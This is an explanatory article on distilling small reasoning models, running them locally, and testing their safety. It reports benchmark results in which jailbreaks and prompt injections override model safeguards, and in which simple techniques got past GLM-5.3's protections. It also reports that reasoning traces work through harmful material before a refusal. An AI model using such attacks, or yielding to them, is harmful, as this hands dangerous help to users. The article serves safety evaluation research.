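# Safety testing of small distilled reasoning models run on local hardware

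## How small reasoning models are distilled, run locally and tested for safety

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before giving a final answer. Developers can pass much of a large model's reasoning ability on to a far smaller one by training it on the large model's written working, a process called distillation. They then publish the small model as a file that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card or a laptop.

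Once people have downloaded a small reasoning model, its publisher cannot recall it, filter its answers or see what users ask, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on a company's servers. Researchers, publishers and users disagree about whether these models get enough testing. Much of that disagreement is about how people make the models, what hardware they run them on, and what they count as a test.

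### Reasoning models and reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace usually sits between two markers that let an application show or hide it, and the answer follows the closing marker.

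The best-documented case is still DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Newer models have long overtaken it, but the company published its parameters and most of the training recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the initial experiment, R1-Zero, the reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, not on the content of the reasoning trace.

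Reasoning traces grew long during this training. On competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model without this kind of reasoning, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

### From teacher to student

Small models improve more from fine-tuning on a large model's reasoning traces than from their own reinforcement learning. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the same starting model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's output.

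Training a small model on a large model's outputs predates reasoning models. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) proposed it for machine translation, where a trained large model translates the training set and a small model learns from those translations instead of the originals. To distill a reasoning model, a developer first collects prompts, mostly problems with checkable answers. The teacher (the large model) generates several traces and answers for each prompt, and a filter discards the bad ones. The developer then fine-tunes the student (the small model) on the rest, which means continuing its training on a new, comparatively small body of text.

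For R1, the first three steps yielded 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. About 395,000 cover mathematics, 211,000 code, 178,000 general tasks such as writing and role-play, and 20,000 science and logic. DeepSeek-AI kept only correct responses to the reasoning prompts, and dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The breakdown has no category for refusals of dangerous requests, but the general samples reuse training data from an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and may include some refusals.

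The order of the training stages also matters for safety. DeepSeek-AI collected the reasoning traces from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate copy) of R1 that had finished only the first round of reinforcement learning. It added rewards for harmless responses in a second round, after collecting the traces. The student models therefore learned their reasoning from an earlier version of R1 than the one DeepSeek-AI released.

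### What the student learns from

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters, written θ, to lower a number called the loss. Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{trace}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student assigns more probability to the exact text the teacher wrote.

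A richer form of distillation uses every probability the teacher assigned, including those for tokens it did not produce. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define this loss one position at a time. Write q_t(v) for the probability that the teacher gives token v at position t, and p_t(v) for the student's probability for the same token after the same text. The loss at that position adds up over every token v in the vocabulary:

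$$L_{\text{full}}(t) = -\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log p_t(v) = H(q_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

H(q_t) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of its spread, and training the student cannot change it. Training can only reduce the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the teacher's trace contains the top candidate, the trace loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises that token's probability at the expense of all the others. The full-distribution loss is about 0.89. Of this, 0.80 is the teacher's entropy, and training can remove the other 0.09 by moving all three probabilities towards the teacher's.

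The two losses are closely related. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains that, in translation, the ideal loss sums over every output the teacher could write. Nobody can compute that sum, so practitioners keep only the teacher's most probable output. Developers of reasoning models use sampled outputs instead. Over enough unfiltered samples, the trace loss at a given position averages out to the full-distribution loss. Filtering breaks that equivalence, because a student that sees only correct traces imitates how the teacher behaves when it gets the answer right. Under either loss, the student gets direct guidance only on the prompts the developer included.

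Matching the teacher's full distribution requires access to its probabilities and, in the standard form, a vocabulary shared with the student, whereas training on traces requires only text. Anyone who can obtain a teacher's output can therefore attempt to train on traces, even without help from the teacher's developer.

### The six R1 students

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six open models on the roughly 800,000 samples, passing over the data two or three times.

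| Student's size (parameters) | Starting model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

GPT-4o, a leading chat model of the day, scored 9.3% on the same school mathematics contest, below even the smallest student. DeepSeek-AI did not train the students with reinforcement learning. It wrote that doing so could improve their performance substantially, but left that work to other researchers. The students were therefore not trained with the harmlessness rewards that shaped the final R1. The company reported the students' scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, while its safety evaluation covered the teacher.

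Others soon repeated the method. In May 2025 the model-sharing company Hugging Face published 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science, with a training script for a single server of eight GPUs. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* model card describes the resulting student as a further-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The student came close to DeepSeek's own 7B model in a comparison that covered only capability. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project page gives the student 52.7% and DeepSeek's model 51.3% on AIME 2024, and 89.0% and 93.5% respectively on the MATH-500 problem set.

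### Distillation in 2026

A student model that learns by copying a teacher's text is trained only to continue the teacher's words. In use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training set. Song and Zheng note that, in the worst case, a small error rate ε over T steps can produce a total error that grows with εT². Doubling the length of a trace could then quadruple that total, which is a problem for models that write thousands of tokens.

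On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher score its tokens, so the guidance applies to situations the student actually encounters. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, finds the method in the public reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers. Their uses of it include training weak models with strong ones and merging several specialist models into one.

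Text-only distillation also continues. In October 2026, *Stepwise-Querying* described a way to distil reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 without their parameters, probabilities or hidden reasoning. The method prompts the teacher for a brief solution, then for expansions of it, and uses only that visible text. Individuals distil models too. The Hugging Face user rico03 offers *Qwen3.6-27B — Claude Opus Reasoning Distilled · GGUF*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on about 14,000 reasoning traces from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, less than a fiftieth of the R1 sample count.

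### What fits on a local machine

That 27B model is a convenient case for working out what a home computer can run. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, and a model runs fastest when all of them sit in the graphics card's own memory. Developers commonly work with 16 bits per parameter, which is two bytes, so 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy and with effects on safety behaviour that need tests of their own. At 4 bits the sum is

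27 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 13.5 GB.

The 4-bit file that rico03 recommends to most users is 16.5 GB. It averages about 4.9 bits per parameter rather than 4 because the format stores scaling factors next to the 4-bit numbers and keeps some parameters at higher precision. On a 24 GB card, the file leaves about 7.5 GB free. The model's working memory uses part of that space and grows with every token, so long reasoning traces take up more of it. The same page offers versions from about 10 GB (2-bit) to 28.6 GB (8-bit), and each is a slightly different model.

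At 4.9 bits per parameter, the 32B R1 student would need about 20 GB and the 70B student about 43 GB. The 70B student is too big for a 24 GB card but fits comfortably in some laptops. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026), an NVIDIA announcement from October, lists machines from six manufacturers with up to 128 GB of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip. At the same precision, 128 GB would hold a model with roughly 200 billion parameters, before allowing for the operating system and working memory.

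Much larger models can also run on a single graphics card if the rest of the machine is powerful enough. *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a December report on the Japanese site Local Model Watch, describes a test in which the firm Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its original precision, on one 24 GB gaming card. Ordinary system memory held what did not fit on the card, about 468 GiB. Short requests averaged 43 tokens per second, faster than most people read, but a prompt of 128,000 tokens took more than three minutes to process before the reply began. The test used a server with a data-centre processor, and Axel Labs has not released the software. The result still weakens the assumption that running a model locally means running a small one, though small models have the advantage of running on hardware people already own.

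### How a safety test works

A basic safety test consists of a set of prompts, the model's responses, and a judge that labels each response. The judge is usually another language model, because people cannot read thousands of answers for every release.

To test R1's safety, for example, DeepSeek-AI divided harmful content into 28 subcategories and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. With English translations, that made 1,120 prompts. GPT-4o labelled every response as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer that acknowledges the risk), or rejected. The company checked a sample of the labels against human judgement and found over 95% agreement. R1 on its own gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the prompts and rejected 5.6%.

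The model declined 5.6% of the prompts, which is its refusal rate. Refusal rate is a poor measure of safety because a model can respond to a risky question with a warning and no harmful detail. OpenAI's o1 declined 50.4% of the same prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 3.6%, but their unsafe rates were similar (9.0% and 10.7%).

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, declining harmless requests. Testers measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 250 such prompts from a set called XSTest, which includes a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The two measures belong together because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts but fail on these.

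The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful answer. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play, false premises or other misleading instructions. When DeepSeek-AI combined its test questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, R1's unsafe rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. On the company's own service, the rate under the same attack was 4.3%, because an external filter flags risky conversations by keyword and passes them to a second model for review. The downloaded parameters don't include that filter, so people who run a model locally get its unfiltered behaviour unless they build their own filter, as DeepSeek-AI advises developers to do.

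Safety scores from different tests are rarely comparable. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, unfiltered R1 had a safety score of 35.0% with its reasoning trace visible and 58.0% with the trace hidden. DeepSeek-AI attributed the weak result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which many readers would not group with requests about weapons or fraud. The company had also replaced the benchmark's original judge, a smaller model whose labels it found unreliable, with GPT-4o. A safety percentage means little unless readers know which prompts and judge were used, how the trace was treated and whether a filter was on.

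### Three possible comparisons

Even the score from a well-run safety test needs a baseline for comparison. A distilled student can be compared with its teacher, its starting model, or a safety-tuned model of the same size.

Comparing a student with its teacher shows whether the student learned safe behaviour along with the reasoning. However, the two models differ in size as well as training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. For the R1 students, the teacher being tested also differs from the checkpoint that supplied the traces, which had not yet had the second round of reinforcement learning.

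Comparing a student with its starting model holds size constant and isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues could compare the 70B student with both its starting model, Llama 3.3, and its teacher, R1. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts drawn from government and company policies, the student's responses were safe 46.0% of the time, compared with 52.9% for Llama 3.3 and 51.6% for R1. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the student scored 22.3%, Llama 3.3 27.1% and R1 7.4%. The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on both tests, but compared with R1 it was less safe on the policy prompts and much safer on the cyberattack prompts.

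Small gaps in either comparison should be interpreted carefully because they can come from only a few prompts. The student fully refused 11 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts (4.4%), and Llama 3.3 refused 6 (2.4%).

The 70B student is also a special case, because its starting model had already been safety-tuned. The other five started from models without the instruction-following and safety training of a finished chat assistant. Such models have little trained refusal behaviour to lose, so a student could refuse as often as its starting model and still answer most harmful requests. For those five, a more informative comparison is with a safety-tuned model of the same size, such as the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B for the 14B student. This is also closest to a user's actual choice, since someone with a 24 GB card chooses among the models that fit on it.

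## Four views on whether these models are tested well enough

Views on whether small distilled models need more testing depend partly on what people think goes wrong with them. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Researchers who repair reasoning models blame the training data and think a modest amount of extra training can fix the problem. Some advocates of open models doubt that distillation adds much danger. A fourth group, including some Korean researchers, blames institutions, because developers document and test their main models but that work rarely extends to the versions people run.

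Apart from the repair researchers, these people were mostly considering larger models or distillation in general, so some of their arguments need extending before they apply to a model on a laptop.

### Copied capability without matching safeguards

The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February. The argument has four steps:

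1. A leading model could help people develop biological weapons or attack computer systems, so US companies build safeguards against those uses.
2. A rival that trains on the model's outputs gains powerful abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.
3. The rival's model is unlikely to retain the safeguards.
4. If the rival publishes its model, the unprotected abilities spread beyond any one government's control.

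OpenAI made a similar case on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), explains the reasoning behind the third step. Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The original model may decline dangerous requests, but a model that has copied only the skill might not.

OpenAI supported the second step with an experiment. Its researchers trained two copies of one model on programming and defensive security work done by a model from its leading Astra class. One copy learned from the full reasoning traces and the other from the summaries that users see. After light reinforcement learning, the copy trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the other scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, a second security test, they scored 38.4% and 30.6%.

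Those results are for a reasoning allowance of about 520,000 tokens, weighted by type. At about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with 13.6% for full traces and 18.0% for summaries. The smaller allowance is more realistic on a home machine, where long traces take up scarce memory. All these scores measure capability, so they support the claim that skills transfer, but the claim that safeguards don't transfer needs separate evidence.

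Anthropic has changed how it states that second claim. In February it predicted that copied models were unlikely to keep their safeguards. In October it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released such models without "proportionally robust safeguards". The later version is easier to defend because it concerns what companies have released, regardless of what happens inside the student model during training. It also allows that a developer could distil a model and then make it safe.

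One of Anthropic's examples is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of distilling the cyber skills of leading US models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Filters, which a downloaded model lacks, may explain part of that gap. GLM-5.3 is also a frontier-class model, so the result is weak evidence about a distilled model with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

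Neither company objects to distillation as such. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, also accepts authorised distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) but warns about the "adversarial" kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another.

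The main targets of the complaint are competitors. Anthropic's February statement accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treated such campaigns as a breach of their terms of service because the copying served to train competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that rivals copy, and both support export controls on advanced chips, which would also slow those rivals. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

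The distinction between authorised and unauthorised copying matters much less for testing. DeepSeek didn't need permission to train its six distilled models on R1's output, but it published only capability scores for them. rico03 is a hobbyist, not a rival laboratory, and used 14,000 Claude traces, less than a thousandth of the 16 million exchanges. But if training on traces doesn't transfer safeguards, that should be true in all three cases.

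The companies' remedies mostly aim to prevent copying. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards. Such defences may reduce future copying, but they don't protect people who have already downloaded a copy.

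### Missing safety data and a modest repair

Researchers who publish repair methods see a more ordinary fault. They think a distilled reasoning model answers harmful requests because its training rewarded it for working towards an answer and gave it few examples of when to decline. Papers that take this view include STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which appeared in April 2025. Each introduced a set of safety training examples and tried it on models distilled from R1.

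The R1 recipe fits that explanation well. Its 800,000 samples, mostly mathematics and code, did little to teach the students to refuse, and most of the starting models lacked a chat assistant's safety training.

These problems can arise even when no larger model wrote the training text. Fine-tuning on harmless examples written by people can also weaken a model's safety. So can reinforcement learning leave a model with the same gap, as it did with R1-Zero, whose reward didn't measure safety. Large models can have these problems too. R1 is hundreds of times larger than its smallest distilled model, and without its filter it still gave unsafe responses far more often than OpenAI's o1.

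If missing examples are the cause, adding some should help. STAR-1 contains about 1,000 examples and RealSafe-R1 about 15,000, both far fewer than the original 800,000. The RealSafe-R1 team generated its examples with R1, instructing it to reason about safety and refuse where appropriate. The teacher's outputs can therefore pass on safe behaviour too, if the developer asks for it and keeps the results in the training set.

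This view strengthens the case for testing in one respect. If a publisher can repair a student model with a few thousand examples, the cost of the repair is a poor excuse for releasing the model untested. Testing could also show the publisher which requests those examples need to cover.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that any reasonable set of refusals will do. They trained three small open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks in several languages, but the training made the models less safe. These were not reasoning models of the R1 kind, so the result doesn't refute the repair researchers. It does mean that a publisher should test a model again after a repair.

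### Little added harm from a small model

Advocates of open models often measure danger differently. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with tools such as closed models and search engines.

Suppose someone planning a cyberattack has a 2.0% chance of success with existing tools and a 2.1% chance once a new model comes out. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. That figure could be the same whether the model refused 5% or 50% of dangerous requests, because marginal risk depends on the other tools the attacker can turn to as well as on the model's behaviour.

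In July, Sokhansanj (2026) raised a similar question in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. He argued that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions on AI models. He was writing about the dispute over Chinese developers copying leading US models, but the question applies at least as well to small student models, which usually give an attacker less capability.

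Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, disputes that distillation makes a model suspect. In *The distillation panic*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls distillation an industry-standard technique. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. He describes using closed services to distil as a longstanding grey area. If so many developers distil, a tester can infer little about how dangerous a model is from the fact that it is distilled.

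In a Harvard lecture in October, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) also said that more openness would foster safety, and listed scientific understanding among the reasons people want open models. Published parameters let outsiders run their own tests, as Zhou and colleagues did with R1's 70B student. But this protects users only if someone chooses a particular model and pays to test it.

The marginal-risk argument is fairly persuasive for the R1 students when the attacker is an expert. DeepSeek published R1 along with its students, so a well-equipped attacker already had the stronger model. By this argument, testers should spend their limited time on models that add new dangerous abilities, and a 7B student that can't do much harm needs only light checks.

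The argument is weaker for everyone else, because in January 2025 few people could run R1 at home, while many could run a 7B model distilled from it, privately and without a filter. The comparison with existing tools also becomes more lenient over time, because each published model becomes one of those tools. A series of releases can therefore raise the total risk considerably even if each adds only a little.

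Marginal risk is also harder to apply to users who mean no harm. Someone who asks for medical advice or help in a crisis may trust the first answer, and the existence of worse models elsewhere does not protect them if that answer is bad. A small model can give bad advice even if it has no capabilities that would worry a security agency.

### Testing that stops at the large developer

European and Californian law already ties its main duties to a rough proxy for capability, the amount of computation used in training. The safety-risk disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention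 these thresholds as one reason many open models fall outside the rules.

Their August paper is the most developed statement of the institutional view. The researchers work at Seoul National University, Chung-Ang University and the Korean internet company NAVER. They studied the model cards (the documents published with each model) of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, and found that popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The quality of the documentation depended more on who had made the model.

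Two of their complaints apply directly to distilled students. First, model cards often contain warnings nobody can check, such as a statement that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of the test, the failures or the attacks that caused them. Second, they describe a hidden heritage problem. When a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and doesn't disclose this in a standard way, users can't tell whether the new model's refusals came from the teacher, the starting model or later safety tuning. They also can't tell whose test results might apply to it.

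Rules on use get lost in a similar way. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models carry both the permissive MIT licence and the licence of the model each was built on. All six learned from the same teacher model and the same data, but the two built on Llama come with Meta's list of prohibited uses, while the four built on Qwen start from a licence without one. Even where restrictions exist, the publisher of a downloadable model usually has no practical way to detect a breach.

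The paper proposes a standard safety card that would name the upstream models, explain where the safety training came from and report tests that others can repeat. It also calls for standard acceptable-use policies and for licences written for open models. A safety card would help someone choose between two student models for a laptop, but it can't make either model safer. Somebody also has to run the tests, which may be easy for DeepSeek but hard for an individual such as rico03.

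The gap continues after a student model is released. People compress it, fine-tune it and use it in languages that the publisher may not have tested, and a result for one version may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety training remains mostly centred on English. A 2025 study, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, argued that developers of national models may underestimate safety while pursuing the untested claim that such models serve local users well.

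These views are partly compatible. A student could lack safeguards because of its training data, be cheap to repair, add little to what an expert attacker can do, and still reach the public without a test that describes it. The disagreements that evidence could settle come down to a few questions:

- Does a distilled student respond to harmful requests less safely than its teacher, its starting model or a safety-tuned model of the same size?
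- If it does, is the cause distillation itself, reasoning training of any kind, or a shortage of safety examples in the data?
- Can a modest amount of safety tuning repair a small student without damaging its reasoning, and does the repair hold under attack, after compression and in other languages?
- How much can a student that runs on a laptop add to the harm people could already do with search engines and larger open models?
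- How often do publishers test the student itself, in the compressed form and the language that people actually use?

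## Does the student behave as safely as its teacher?

R1's distilled students have usually been somewhat less safe than R1 when given direct harmful requests. But R1 itself answered a great many such requests, so even a student that matches it may be unsafe. Other comparisons have produced different results, partly because researchers have sometimes misidentified the model that a student started from.

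### R1 and its 70B student

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on R1, its 70B student, Llama 3.3 (the student's starting model), and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. Four of the tests set openly harmful tasks. Two of these are the AirBench policy prompts and the requests for help with cyberattacks. The third has 500 prompts in which the user tries to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the programs a model writes. The fourth has 200 conversations in which the model is instructed to spear phish another model, which means deceiving a chosen target with tailored messages.

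The other two tests were attacks, one with 810 jailbreaks and the other with 251 prompt injections, in which someone inserts text to override the model's original instructions. The table shows the share of safe responses or failed attacks, so higher is better throughout.

| Test | R1 | 70B student | Llama 3.3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations (AirBench) | 51.6% | 46.0% | 52.9% | 70.1% |
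| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 43.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Spear phishing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 26.1% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 43.4% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 59.8% | 61.0% | 74.9% | 84.5% |

The 70B student came within 7 percentage points of its teacher, R1, on five of the six tests and was 15 points safer on the cyberattack requests. By these totals, the two are about equally safe. But o3-mini was at least 17 points safer than both on every test, so R1 is a low standard to match. OpenAI does not disclose all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so some of its lead may come from safeguards outside the model.

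The totals also combine kinds of request with very different results. On AirBench, the student's responses on criminal activities were safe 51% of the time, compared with 73% for R1. On security risks, the figures were 36% and 50%. The student did slightly better than R1 on hateful and toxic content, with 73% against 69%.

A safety percentage counts a vague unsafe answer the same as a detailed one. To compare how useful the unsafe answers were, Zhou and colleagues took AirBench prompts on which both the student and Llama 3.3 had failed, and scored the responses with two reward models, which rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness. Both reward models rated the student's unsafe answers as more helpful. The student scored 0.847 against Llama 3.3's 0.807 on one scale, and 0.086 against −0.005 on the other. These scales have no natural unit, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

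The phishing results follow the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 5 for persuasion and related skills, the student averaged 1.96, Llama 3.3 averaged 1.61 and R1 averaged 2.89. Llama 3.3 graded all the outputs, including its own. The student seems to have become somewhat better at phishing than its starting model but is still well short of its teacher.

For both student and teacher, the reasoning traces were less safe than the final answers on all four tests where Zhou and colleagues compared them. On AirBench, 46.0% of the student's answers were safe, compared with 40.4% of its traces. On the code interpreter prompts, the figures were 43.2% and 35.0%. The widest gap was on jailbreaks, where 28.7% of answers and 15.3% of traces were safe in this comparison.

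In the more serious cases, the model works through harmful material in its reasoning trace, flags the problem near the end and refuses. In one trace, it discussed ways to get into the United Nations' network before declining to help. Someone who runs the model at home can usually read the trace, so the refusal comes too late to keep the harmful material from them. In milder cases, the model identifies the risk early and looks for a safer response, and the trace includes only general information.

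A second research group, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern in the 70B student. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, they sorted its responses to a set of jailbreaks by whether the trace and the answer were safe. About 80% of the traces were unsafe, compared with 72% of the answers. In 8% of cases an unsafe answer followed a safe trace, and in 17% a safe answer followed an unsafe trace. A tester who reads only the answers would miss the unsafe traces in that 17%. These figures don't show whether the trace determined the answer.

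### All six students in Chinese

Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students, including the smaller ones that more people can run at home than the 70B. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), they used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark covering discrimination, violations of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the security requirements of particular services. It combines multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content with open questions that a model should decline. For the open questions, the researchers recorded how often each model refused, responded responsibly or gave a harmful answer. In describing the evaluation, they don't say who or what judged these answers.

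The tables in the paper include R1 only in an average, but its scores are easy to work out. R1 and the six students together had an average refusal rate of 60.54%, and the six students alone averaged 59.36%. R1's own rate was therefore

7 × 60.54% − 6 × 59.36% ≈ 67.6%.

The same calculation gives R1's other scores. The table below shows each student's score, followed in brackets by the score of the Instruct model (a finished chat assistant) that the researchers paired with that student.

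| Model | Risky content recognised | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 54.4% (51.5%) | 59.0% (59.0%) | 7.1% (15.8%) |
| 7B student | 66.5% (70.0%) | 60.5% (64.2%) | 3.0% (7.1%) |
| 8B student | 76.5% (69.2%) | 59.4% (60.7%) | 3.0% (3.7%) |
| 14B student | 81.9% (91.6%) | 59.4% (63.9%) | 1.3% (0.0%) |
| 32B student | 82.1% (87.7%) | 62.9% (63.7%) | 0.9% (0.0%) |
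| 70B student | 82.6% (87.4%) | 55.1% (52.5%) | 3.5% (6.9%) |
| R1 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 0.7% |

All six students refused less often than R1 and gave harmful answers more often, although the 32B student's harm rate was only about 0.2 points higher. The four largest students were better than R1 at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, so a model can evidently recognise a risk in that format and still answer a risky question from a user.

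The comparison with the Instruct models is less one-sided. On average, the students refused slightly less often (59.4% against 60.7%) and responded responsibly less often (50.7% against 55.6%), but they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). Much of the difference in harmful answers comes from the 1.5B pair, where the Instruct model had an unusually high harm rate. The 14B and 32B students gave some harmful answers, while their Instruct counterparts gave none.

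Discrimination was the students' weakest area. They refused 20% to 28% of the risky questions about it, while the Instruct models refused 26% to 33%. On the multiple-choice questions about discrimination, the 7B student scored 36.1% and its Instruct counterpart scored 61.5%.

### Five students with no safety training to lose

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom present these pairs as the same model before and after distillation. According to DeepSeek-AI's list of starting models, that is true only of the 70B student. The other five started from the base versions of these models, which lack a chat assistant's safety training.

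The 14B student scored 81.9% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 91.6%. This gap is not evidence that distillation removed anything, because the two models were trained in different ways from the same base model.

Distillation looks less harmful to safety when these students are compared with the models they actually started from. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models, including several R1 students. They too describe the 14B and 32B starting models as base models without instruction tuning. Distillation made the 32B student better at resisting misleading text at the end of a request, but the 7B and 14B students improved negligibly over their starting models.

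Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distillation for reasoning systematically degrades safety, and they rank the R1 students among the three most vulnerable of the 13 model families they tested. The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attacks, so it is a poor guide to how a student handles ordinary requests. It also doesn't distinguish a student that lost its safeguards from one that never had any.

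The distinction matters most to the publisher. If distillation erases safety training, the publisher needs to use a distillation method that preserves more of it or restore it afterwards. If the starting model never had that training, the publisher has left out a step. Someone choosing a model to download has less reason to care which explanation is right, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was safer than the 14B student on every overall measure in the Chinese benchmark.

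Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom also tried adding the missing step by fine-tuning the students on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with worked reasoning. The average refusal rate rose to 66.9%, close to R1's original 67.6%, and the share of harmful answers fell from 3.1% to about 1.6%. The new training data covered some of the same areas as the benchmark, including discrimination, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar requests. One of the paper's headline figures, an 18.39-point rise in refusals across R1 and the six students, is wrong. The rates in its table rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, a difference of 8.39 points.

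### Students that began with safety training

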